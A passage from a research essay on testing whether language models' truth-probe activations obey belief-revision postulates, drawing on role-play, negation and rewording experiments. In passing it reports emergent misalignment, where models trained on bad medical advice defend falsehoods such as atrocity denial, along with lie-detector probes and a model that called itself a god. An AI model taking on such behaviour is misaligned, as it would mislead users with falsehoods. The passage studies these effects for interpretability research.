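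In role-play, a player and their character can have different beliefs. In an example from *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Each player keeps track of how both characters think, and Cadenza would break the pretence by talking about the Navier–Stokes equations. If the Queen announces that the bridge has fallen, Cadenza should believe her, but Callum should believe only that the bridge has fallen in the game. The AGM postulates can apply to both sets of beliefs, but a tester has to decide beforehand whether the probe should measure the character's beliefs or the player's.

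Pretence can also convey information about the actual world. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives the example of using the pretence of Orion, the Greek hunter, to point to a region of the sky. The listener learns where to look without believing in the hunter. A test should therefore use pretences that convey no such information.

### Supposing something for the sake of argument

Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, treat supposing as "provisional belief revision". The agent temporarily accepts a sentence S and adjusts her other opinions to fit. How she should adjust them depends on the grammatical mood. The indicative "Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy" calls for the opinions she would have if she learned that he didn't. She knows that somebody shot Kennedy, so she should conclude that it was someone else. The subjunctive "Suppose that Oswald hadn't shot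 Kennedy" calls for her opinions about how things would be if a small miracle had made S true, so she should conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

For indicative suppositions, Eva and colleagues use AGM revision and conditionalization. For subjunctive ones, they use Katsuno and Mendelzon's update together with imaging, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976. Imaging assumes that every possible world has a single closest world in which S is true. Worlds where S is true keep their probability, and every other world hands its probability to its closest S-world:

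c_S(w) = c(w) + Σ c(w′),

where w is an S-world and the sum runs over the worlds w′ in which S is false and whose closest S-world is w.

Suppose an agent is certain that somebody shot Kennedy, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to Oswald having done it and 0.05 to someone else. If she conditionalizes on Oswald's innocence, the probability that someone else did it rises to 0.05/0.05 = 1. If she images on it instead, the 0.95 moves to worlds where Oswald missed and Kennedy was unharmed, and the probability of another gunman stays at 0.05. The correct score after the same change of premise can therefore be near 1 or near 0.05. A tester who treated the two Oswald sentences as rewordings of one premise would record a violation of extensionality when the model had responded correctly to their difference in grammar.

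Supposition makes the success postulate easier to test. A model may have good reason not to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but that is no reason to refuse to suppose it. Eva and colleagues consider success part of supposing, because someone who doesn't accept a claim within the supposition has hardly supposed it. They add that even Levi, who was highly critical of the AGM model as a theory of belief revision, thought it fared better as an account of supposition.

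A tester can also compare several suppositions that start from the same beliefs. The AGM model has two supplementary postulates for this, one of which is superexpansion:

K∗(S ∧ S′) ⊆ Cn(K∗S ∪ {S′}).

Superexpansion requires that whatever an agent accepts when she supposes both S and S′ follows from S′ and what she accepts when she supposes S alone. If a model's score for "the ferry is full" reaches the threshold when it supposes that the bridge is closed and that today is a holiday, then its score for "either today is not a holiday or the ferry is full" must reach the threshold when it supposes only that the bridge is closed. Eva and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent satisfies superexpansion at any threshold above ½, so a violation is an error whichever of these thresholds the tester chooses.

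### Testing whether a supposition stays within its scope

A supposition should change conclusions inside its scope and leave beliefs unchanged once the agent drops it. In the harbour example, the ferry had a 0.40 probability of being full, or about 0.77 if the bridge was closed. The tester adds "Suppose the bridge is closed" to the context and scores two sentences, "On that supposition, the ferry is full" and "In fact, the ferry is full". A coherent agent gives them 0.77 and 0.40. The context then continues with "Now set that supposition aside", after which the plain sentence "The ferry is full" should score 0.40 again. Any remaining difference is a residue:

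residue(X) = score of X after the supposition ends − score of X before it began.

Two comparisons help to interpret the scores. The first replaces the supposition with the question "Is the bridge closed?", which mentions the premise without asking anyone to suppose it. In the second, a fully trusted source asserts the premise. The ferry should then score 0.77 as well, because an indicative supposition calls for the opinions the agent would have on learning S.

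An ideal agent's beliefs are the same after she drops a supposition as before she made it, but a limited agent can learn something by supposing. If she supposes S and derives a contradiction, she should afterwards believe that S is false. The test therefore needs suppositions whose consequences are easy to derive and give the model no reason to change its beliefs.

No published experiment appears to have run this test on activations. Models may represent hypothetical material in a distinctive way, though the evidence is slight. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe for implanted falsehoods drew partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. They suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat as it represents hypotheticals.

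### Conversations that reverse truth scores

The closest evidence comes from conversations in which a model plays a part. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-no questions, put "Yes" and then "No" into the model's reply, and recorded the activations at that word. A logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave them a factuality direction. They summarized its scores as a margin,

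margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's output before the sigmoid. A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one that the ranking has reversed.

The margin cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, so a change in the probe's offset does not affect it. It also hides information needed to test the postulates, because a margin near zero could mean that the model accepts both answers or neither. In one conversation, all the answers drifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, which the margin alone would not show.

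In a warm-up experiment, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model then answers two questions wrongly. This reversed the margin on questions outside the probe's training set. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model ought to give, so they refitted it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts and used this more robust probe in the main experiments.

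The researchers replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

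| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The table gives the share of questions that Gemma answered correctly. The consciousness results depend on a debatable label, since the answer labeled "factual" is that the model has no conscious experience. The chakra results do not have this problem, and the model got every chakra question wrong. Its answers about its own identity also became less accurate, which is unsurprising after a conversation in which it claimed to be a god.

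Several variations suggest that the role matters as well as the content. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched depending on which side was speaking. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin, and a story about a language model that gains consciousness moved it more, but much less than the conversations did. Whether Gemma or the researchers wrote Gemma's side of the consciousness conversation made little difference.

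Lampinen and colleagues also came close to testing for residue. After the chakras conversation, they added a turn in which the user reveals that the exchange was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. They suggest that playing the critic may have made the model less confident in general.

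The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Size may explain this, or the smallest model may just be worse at following a long context. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so it could not be tested further. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem. After a long conversation, the directions it found often ranked even general facts worse than chance.

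The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct reply is "Yes". Pushing activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to chakra questions in an empty context, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. On consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation.

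They interpret the reversals as role-play, not as changes in what the model believes. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They tested few conversations because each one needs its own questions. The main probe reads activations after the answer is already in the text, so it cannot show that represented factuality causes the answer. Asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing, and the mechanism behind the reversals is unknown.

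### Historical characters and their false beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black, seems to suggest the opposite. They made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. Both sets are false today, so a difference between their scores can show the character's influence.

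A system prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama identify itself as that person in every trial. The prompt lowered the probe's scores for false statements in general, but lowered them less for false statements the character believed. At layer 56, the difference between the two reductions was 0.86 on the probe's unscaled output, and it was positive for all 15 characters. The character's false beliefs still scored close to other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model speaks as the character while largely keeping its own representation of the facts.

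They also changed the model's weights. In role-play training, they trained the model on 300 answers in character. In a more thorough method, which they call character training, they wrote down the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, misbehaves much more widely. They refitted the probe to each trained model and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

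The researchers ran two behavioural tests alongside the probes. In one, they put a false claim in the model's reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in truth score of selected falsehoods | Model defends false claims | Model reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
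| Role-play | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After role-play training, the characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scaled probe, still below the midpoint. The same models defended 64.9% of true statements that the character would also have accepted, so a general tendency to back down does not fully explain why they readily retracted the false ones.

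The +0.05 and the +0.28 come from different statements, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. The misaligned model's +0.28 is an average for denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators, the two categories whose scores rose most. Scores rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories and only 0.03 for endorsements of violence. Misaligned models also defended false claims of every type, including ordinary factual errors whose scores had barely risen, so a model's willingness to defend a claim is weak evidence that it represents the claim as true.

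Refitting the probe does not fully explain the larger shift. Emergent misalignment turned Llama's truth direction considerably (the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58), but a frozen probe gave an even larger rise for atrocity denial, 0.48 against 0.29. More training does not fully explain the shift either. With about 7,000 examples each, training Llama to play Ada Lovelace raised the scores of her false beliefs by 0.17, while the misaligned model's scores for atrocity statements rose by 0.44.

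Within the role-play models, statements with higher probe scores were also more likely to be kept when challenged. The rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below the average to 27% for those scoring one above. However, Sturgeon and colleagues took these scores at layer 30, where they found that a probe fitted to raw text did no better than chance on statements in the chat format, so the layer 56 results are more trustworthy.

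### Why the two experiments might disagree

Both groups doubt that role-play changes what a model believes. They disagree about whether it changes the truth score, and their experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B |
| Context | A conversation about the claims | A description of a character, or training in the role |
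| Topics | Consciousness and chakras | Outdated beliefs about science and history |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | End of a statement in the user's turn |
| Probe data | Yes-no questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements without chat formatting |

The choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also used Gemma 3 27B, with system prompts that made it play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper's new probe had an AUROC of at least 0.900 for truth on every model tested, so Gemma's truth representation does not always reverse when the model takes on a role.

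The token's position cannot explain everything either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* placed true and false answers in the model's own turn under the same character's system prompt, and its new probe still scored 0.976 on Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results barely changed when they put statements in the model's turn. But neither experiment measured the score at a bare "Yes" or "No" late in a long conversation, where the token may depend more on what the character has been saying.

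Probe training can cause a reversal. On the same paired answers from Llama, a probe trained on a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", had an AUROC of 0.328, while the new probe, whose training included instructed wrong answers, did not reverse. The Gemma result is therefore more puzzling, because opposite-day examples are a similar safeguard and the margin still reversed. Those examples teach a probe to discount an instruction to invert every answer, which may not help when a character is sincere about one topic and accurate about everything else.

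The context and the topics seem the most promising explanation. The chakras conversation is full of claims about chakras, whereas a prompt describing Darwin need not mention the aether. When Slocum and colleagues prompted Llama with arguments for false facts, the prompts did reverse a standard truth probe, unless the facts were egregious. Gemma also got only 77.8% of the chakra questions right to begin with, so its beliefs about chakras may have been weaker than Llama's about nineteenth-century physics.

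Content alone does not explain why the margin changed with the speaker in the argument between two copies of a model, since the earlier text stayed in place. It also does not explain why the story about a conscious language model had so little effect. One possible mechanism is the influence of earlier false text on later predictions, which Ravfogel and colleagues linked to the truth direction in Llama 3 8B. But that alone would also make the model worse at general facts, and Gemma still got 95% of those right. The best guess is that truth scores reverse when the model has apparently been arguing for the claims itself, and that a character description without such arguments has a much smaller effect.

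### An experiment that would decide

An easy first step is to swap the two papers' measurements. A researcher could ask Llama, playing Darwin, whether light travels through an aether and read the score at "Yes" and "No" with a probe trained on opposite-day examples. She could then replay the chakras conversation to Gemma and score plain statements about chakras in the user's turn, using a probe fitted to raw text at a layer where it still works in the chat format. If the reversal appears only with the measurement that first showed it, the two papers' findings about the models do not conflict.

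If it doesn't, the next step is to hold the claim fixed and vary how it enters the context. Both models would read the same arguments for the aether in four versions: spoken by the model as Darwin, spoken by the user, told in a story, and offered as a supposition. A fifth version would omit the arguments and keep only the description of Darwin. The chakra claims would appear in the same five versions, with a modern guru in place of Darwin. Several frozen probes would score every statement at the same token positions, with unrelated facts as anchors.

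If the reversal occurred only when the model spoke as Darwin, that would suggest the role caused it. If the user's arguments and the story had the same effect, the content alone would be enough to produce it. If the reversal occurred for claims about chakras but not the aether, the most likely reason would be the strength of the model's earlier beliefs, which the researcher could check by choosing claims with matching starting scores. If different probes gave different answers on the same activations, the measurement would be at fault.

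Finally, the researcher would end the role-play with a neutral message that the game is over, then score the claims again. The correction after the chakras conversation is a less clean test, because the model moved from the role of a mystic to that of a critic. If the score for the aether returned to its starting value after the neutral message, the earlier rise would reflect the role of Darwin. A lasting rise would suggest that the pretence had changed the model's own view, at least for the rest of the conversation.

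## Consistency and irrelevance of syntax: negations, consequences and rewordings

The beliefs that a probe reads from a model should meet three requirements, whether the model speaks for itself or as Darwin. Consistency means that if Darwin believes that light travels through an aether, he should not also believe that there is no aether. Closure means that he should believe the obvious consequences of the aether's existence, and extensionality means that the wording of a claim should not affect whether he believes it. A tester can check all three with the same material: a premise, its negation, a few consequences and several rewordings.

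### A statement and its negation

Write s(X | C) for the probe score of statement X in context C. The simplest test adds two scores:

gap(X | C) = s(X | C) + s(¬X | C) − 1.

Coherent probabilities give a gap of zero. The consistency postulate is much more lenient, because an agent violates it with this pair only if both scores reach the threshold. With t = 0.9, that requires a gap of at least 0.8. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 are incoherent as probabilities but don't violate the postulate, since an agent may believe neither a statement nor its negation.

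The test measures how much the gap changes when the premise enters the context, but the probe alone can produce such a change. A linear probe's score is σ(z), and a pair is coherent when its two values of z are equal and opposite. Suppose a premise adds 0.5 to every z. The scores of a pair at 1 and −1 move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.82 and 0.38, which sum to 1.20, a gap of 0.20. A pair at 4 and −4 ends up with a gap of only 0.02. The anchor statements should therefore include some that the model is unsure about, because the shift would be hard to detect with only well-known facts such as the location of Paris.

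Contrast-consistent search can't be tested this way, because it minimises the square of the gap while fitting the probe. A small gap afterwards is evidence that the fitting worked, but not necessarily of anything else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) fitted such probes to LLaMA 30B, using plain statements paired with their negations. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for the plain statements and 0.035 for the negated ones, which add up to almost 1, but only about half the statements in each group were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Its accuracy was 55%, and the lowest possible is 50% because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Normalising the two groups separately, a step meant to prevent this, did not help.

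The method's confidence loss also pushes the probe's scores toward 0 and 1, whatever the model's degree of belief. A probe that returns 0.6 and 0.4, for example, can lower its loss by returning 0.99 and 0.01. The scores are at best a guide to which statement the model accepts, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence can never single out truth, since the probability that X is true and commonly believed and the probability that X is false or not commonly believed also sum to 1. This slightly overstates the problem, because a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would apply the same standard to ¬X. For a little-known truth, both scores would be low and sum to less than 1. But on topics where nearly everyone has an opinion, a probe for "most people believe it" would pass about as well as a probe for truth.

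### Why early probes failed on negated statements

Probes fitted to labelled statements have no such sum built in, but early ones, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, still failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30B and trained them on affirmative statements. The probes then classified only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figures suggest that the probes were detecting some signal but reading it with the wrong sign.

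Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

a = μ + τ·t_G + τπ·t_P,

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with polarity, that is, with the presence of a "not". Among plain statements, true and false differ along t_G + t_P. Among negated ones, they differ along t_G − t_P. If a probe points along the difference for plain statements, it separates negated ones by an amount proportional to

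(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

When the polarity component is the longer of the two, this number is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

The same algebra shows that the choice of probe direction can produce an apparent violation of consistency. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so it scores high. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, and its position along the probe, measured from μ, is proportional to |t_P|² − |t_G|². If the polarity component t_P is larger than t_G, this position is also positive. The probe then gives high scores to both a truth and its negation, and low scores to both a falsehood and its negation, even if the model represents the truth of all four statements correctly.

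Fitting a probe on plain and negated statements together lets a tester estimate the two directions separately. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy for such a probe on simple statements. The probe reached 95% on lies that models told in 52 more realistic scenarios, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Jayabahu points out that his secret-bit game has the same structure, with the user's role replacing polarity and the prescribed answer replacing the polarity-sensitive direction.

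The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Their probes ranked negated statements backwards only in the early layers, which fits the algebra. Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage in the model's layers, not a general fact about how it represents truth.

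Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negation to the models. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
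| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. They also tested only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a deeper layer might have given a better result. Capability may still matter, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of layer choice.

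The paper also tested four kinds of probe on a model with random weights. They scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the direction was not an artifact of the probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three of the topics.

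### Do consequences rise with the premise?

The best evidence on activations still comes from Schouten and colleagues, whose logistic-regression probe scored entailed science answers at about 0.50 without the premises and 0.78 with them. The size of the effect depends heavily on the probe. On the same model and data, and again with probes fitted without premises, a mass-mean probe gave 0.71 and a label-free probe similar to contrast-consistent search gave only 0.55. The model's own output probabilities gave 0.61. Because the label-free probe was only 63% accurate with the premises present, its small response is weak evidence that the model ignored them. Schouten and colleagues nevertheless find the overall coherence too limited to justify attributing beliefs to a model based on current truth probes.

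An average rise doesn't show that any particular consequence rose far enough. If X implies Y, a coherent agent's probability for Y is at least as high as its probability for X, whatever the threshold. A tester can therefore look for pairs in which, after the premise, Y scores below X by more than the measurement error. Conjunctions and disjunctions are an easy source of pairs to test, because "A and B" should never score above A, and "A or B" should never score below it. Bao and colleagues had suitable sentences, but AUROC compares true statements with false ones and doesn't test these inequalities.

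Researchers have tested these requirements in models' answers. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used GPT-4o to generate claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and kept 517 after filtering. They added a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim, then asked seven models for the probability of every statement.

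| | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation miss a total of 1 by more than 0.10 | 72% | 59% |
| Claim and negation miss a total of 1 by more than 0.15 | 64% | 46% |
| More specific claim gets a lower probability | 58% | 66% |
| More general claim gets a higher probability | 72% | 74% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. The last two rows are slightly too strict, because they count ties as failures although probability theory permits them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current systems. The figures help explain how the models in *AGM-Bench* could satisfy consistency at high rates. A model that gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.50 to its negation is incoherent by 0.20, but it hasn't asserted both outright.

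Coherence with related facts may also predict how firmly a model holds an answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that mild interference from the context can make models abandon answers they otherwise give identically every time. Answers that fit the model's answers about related facts were more resistant. This is a reason for revision tests to score related statements before introducing the premise, and not just repeat the same question.

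### Two ways to reword

Tests of extensionality are easy to get wrong because there are two things a tester can reword. One test rewords the premise. Let E and E′ be equivalent premises and X a fixed target:

D_premise(X) = |s(X | E) − s(X | E′)|.

This is the extensionality postulate in numbers, and an ideal agent gives zero for every X. The other test keeps the premise and rewords the target, comparing X with an equivalent X′:

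D_target(X) = |s(X | E) − s(X′ | E)|.

A large value here is a failure of closure, because X and X′ imply each other and a closed belief set contains both or neither. The value can be large even without a premise, so this test also needs a baseline from an empty context.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, changed a model's weights so that it accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", then checked whether it also accepted the rewording "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence "A viper has a brain". Before any edits, their models, which had about 100 million parameters, gave the same answer to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. These results concern outputs of very small models, but the test sentences would suit a probe just as well.

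The size of D_premise is hard to interpret without comparing it to the noise and to the premise's own effect. In the harbour example, the ferry's score rose from 0.40 to 0.78 after "The bridge is closed", and random characters moved it by 0.04. Suppose the score reaches only 0.70 after "It is not the case that the bridge is not closed". The difference of 0.08 is twice the noise but about a fifth of the premise's effect. These comparisons are more informative than checking whether the two scores fall on the same side of the threshold t. That check would count scores of 0.91 and 0.89 as a violation but accept scores of 0.89 and 0.50.

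These are the obvious manipulations. Each can apply to the premise or to the target, and most of them change something besides the wording.

| Manipulation | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The bridge is closed" / "The bridge is shut" | Tone and shades of meaning |
| Double negation | "It is not the case that the bridge is not closed" | Emphasis, and the number of negations the model must process |
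| Order of conjuncts | "The bridge is closed and the ferry is full" / the reverse | Any hint about which happened first |
| Language | "Le pont est fermé" | Where the speaker probably is, and how well the model reads the language |
| Chat position | The same sentence in the system prompt or in the user's message | Who is making the claim |

Adding a double negation or reordering conjuncts produces a sentence that is equivalent to the original by logic alone. "Closed" and "shut" are equivalent because of what the words mean, so the tester has to add their synonymy to the logic before extensionality applies. Moving an unchanged sentence to a different position in the chat changes its source, and a rational agent may trust the two sources differently.

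### Evidence from activations

No published experiment appears to have replaced a premise with an equivalent one and read the same target from the activations. None seems to have tested double negation or the order of conjuncts in targets either. The evidence on premises comes from models' answers, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* found frequently violated extensionality across separate conversations.

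There is more evidence on reworded targets. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to each version for ten models, more than 2,000 probes in all. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Probe performance declined as the text became less predictable to the model, and the decline was roughly four times as steep on exam questions from MMLU as on the simple statements. It was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B, so greater size did not prevent it. Translation reduced performance more than the predictability of the translated text would suggest, although machine translation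 may also have changed some meanings.

Haller and colleagues refitted their probes, so their results don't give D_target directly, but they do suggest that a frozen probe would do poorly. A frozen probe can hardly rank the reworded statements better than a probe fitted to them, so if the refitted probe's ranking gets worse, some statements must have changed their relative scores under the frozen probe too. However, a frozen probe may fail even where a refitted one does well. Haller and colleagues' refitted non-linear probe did as well on negated statements as on plain ones, while Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained mostly on plain statements, failed on negations. Most likely, the activations encode the truth of a negated statement, but not always in a way that a probe fitted to plain statements can detect.

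*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fits a linear probe for a related property, honesty, on TruthfulQA questions. It then applies the probe unchanged after swapping words, altering the syntax, or translating the questions into another language and back. The same design could also be used for truth probes, but a probe might pass by using a superficial cue that survives the paraphrase. This may have happened on Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe separated honest from dishonest perfectly as early as layer 1.

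The text around a target statement also matters. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions fitted to the two versions were almost at right angles, but directions fitted under differently worded requests to judge the statement were closely aligned. A tester who compares rewordings should therefore keep the surrounding text fixed, or its effect will look like a difference in beliefs.

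### How far the postulate binds

Extensionality assumes an agent that recognises every logical equivalence, but recognising one can take a lot of work. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" just means that both are in France. With five cities on the list, "exactly 2" leaves ten possible cases, each specifying which two cities are in France and which three are not. Poulis and colleagues used sentences of both types. Probes fitted to simple facts also worked on the two-city sentences, but a probe fitted to two-city sentences scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to them directly. In Levi's terms, a model that accepts the list of ten cases is also committed to the equivalent "exactly 2" sentence, even if it has not worked out that they are equivalent.

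The choice of wording can also be evidence. In framing experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently when the same options were worded differently. Levinstein and Herrmann note that economists have questioned whether this was irrational, since the participants may have drawn conclusions from what the experimenters did and didn't mention. For example, "The bridge is not closed" suggests that somebody expected it to be closed, while "The bridge is open" doesn't. A careful listener also learns from the speaker's choice of words, so two equivalent premises can lead to different beliefs without violating extensionality, because "the speaker said the bridge is open" and "the speaker said the bridge is not closed" aren't equivalent. A tester can remove most of this information by stating in the context that a program picks between the two wordings at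 random.

Hyperintensional theories of belief raise a deeper objection. They allow an agent to believe one of two logically equivalent sentences without believing the other. For example, "The bridge is closed" is equivalent to "The bridge is closed, and either every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes or not every one is", but a child can believe the first without thinking about primes. Some of these theories therefore give each belief a topic as well as truth conditions, and count equivalent sentences as the same belief only if they share a topic. On such a view, extensionality is false as a general principle, and a model that treats the two sentences differently may not be making a mistake.

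A model has no good reason to react differently to "The bridge is closed and the ferry is full" and "The ferry is full and the bridge is closed" if the context makes clear that both describe the same moment and that chance decided the order. The two sentences have the same topic, and recognizing that they are equivalent takes almost no computation. On the most fine-grained theories, beliefs have the structure of sentences, so these would be two different beliefs. But this shows only that an agent could hold one without the other, which doesn't justify drawing different conclusions from them.

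A practical test is to rank the rewordings by difficulty, from swapped conjuncts through double negation to the ten-case sentences, and measure D_premise at each step. If D_premise grows with difficulty, limited computation is a plausible explanation. That explanation fails if swapping two conjuncts moves the target's score as much as the hardest rewording does, and clearly more than random characters do.

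## Minimal change: whether other beliefs stay as they were

A premise about a bridge has only a few consequences and rewordings worth testing, but a model has countless other beliefs, and a rational update should leave nearly all of them unchanged. Belief revision theorists usually call this minimal change, a phrase that covers three demands. Inclusion rules out unsupported additions, so a model should not conclude that the harbour master has resigned just because it learns that the bridge is closed. Vacuity rules out losing old beliefs when the premise is consistent with them. The third demand is that unrelated beliefs stay stable even when the premise contradicts an old belief, so a model that was wrong about the bridge should still believe that copper conducts electricity.

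The inclusion postulate, K∗p ⊆ K+p, only limits what the agent may add to its beliefs, although Almeida and Casals describe it as preserving as much of the original belief set as possible. An agent who learns where Massaguassú is and forgets that Paris is in France satisfies inclusion and the other five postulates, and one of the AGM model's constructions produces such an agent.

### Full meet revision

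To revise K by p, an agent first contracts it by ¬p. The remainders are the maximal subsets of K that do not imply ¬p, and contraction keeps only the beliefs that the best remainders share. In full meet contraction the agent selects all the remainders, which seems impartial when she has no reason to prefer one.

Suppose a person believes that the bridge is open and that copper conducts electricity, and has no beliefs on any other subject. She then learns that the bridge is closed. There are two remainders, which are sets that keep as many of her old beliefs as possible without implying that the bridge is open. One contains "Copper conducts electricity". The other contains "Either the bridge is open or copper does not conduct electricity", which she believed only because she thought the bridge was open. No remainder can contain both sentences, since together they imply that the bridge is open.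 She keeps only the beliefs found in every remainder, so she loses her belief about copper.

The argument works for any consistent belief set K that contains ¬p. Take an old belief X that does not follow from p.

1. K contains ¬p ∨ ¬X, because this follows from ¬p.
2. On its own, ¬p ∨ ¬X does not imply ¬p. If it did, ¬X would imply ¬p, and X would follow from p.
3. Every subset of K that does not imply ¬p is part of some remainder, so some remainder contains ¬p ∨ ¬X.
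4. That remainder does not contain X, because X and ¬p ∨ ¬X together imply ¬p.

Only consequences of p can therefore belong to every remainder, and adding p gives

K∗p = Cn({p}).

This operation satisfies all six postulates. The new belief set is closed, contains p, and is consistent if p is. Extensionality holds because equivalent premises have the same consequences. If p contradicts K, inclusion holds because K+p is the whole language, and vacuity does not apply. If p is consistent with K, K itself is the only remainder and the agent adds p to it. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls this operation the trivial update. It also satisfies the two supplementary postulates, as Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) point out in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, so the full AGM list does not rule it out either.

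An AGM agent can even come to believe the negation of an unrelated belief she held. Suppose she selects only the remainder containing "either the bridge is open or copper does not conduct electricity". When she then adds that the bridge is closed, she must conclude that copper does not conduct electricity. Aravanis and colleagues give the same case in symbols, where an agent who believes a and b learns ¬a and ends up believing ¬b.

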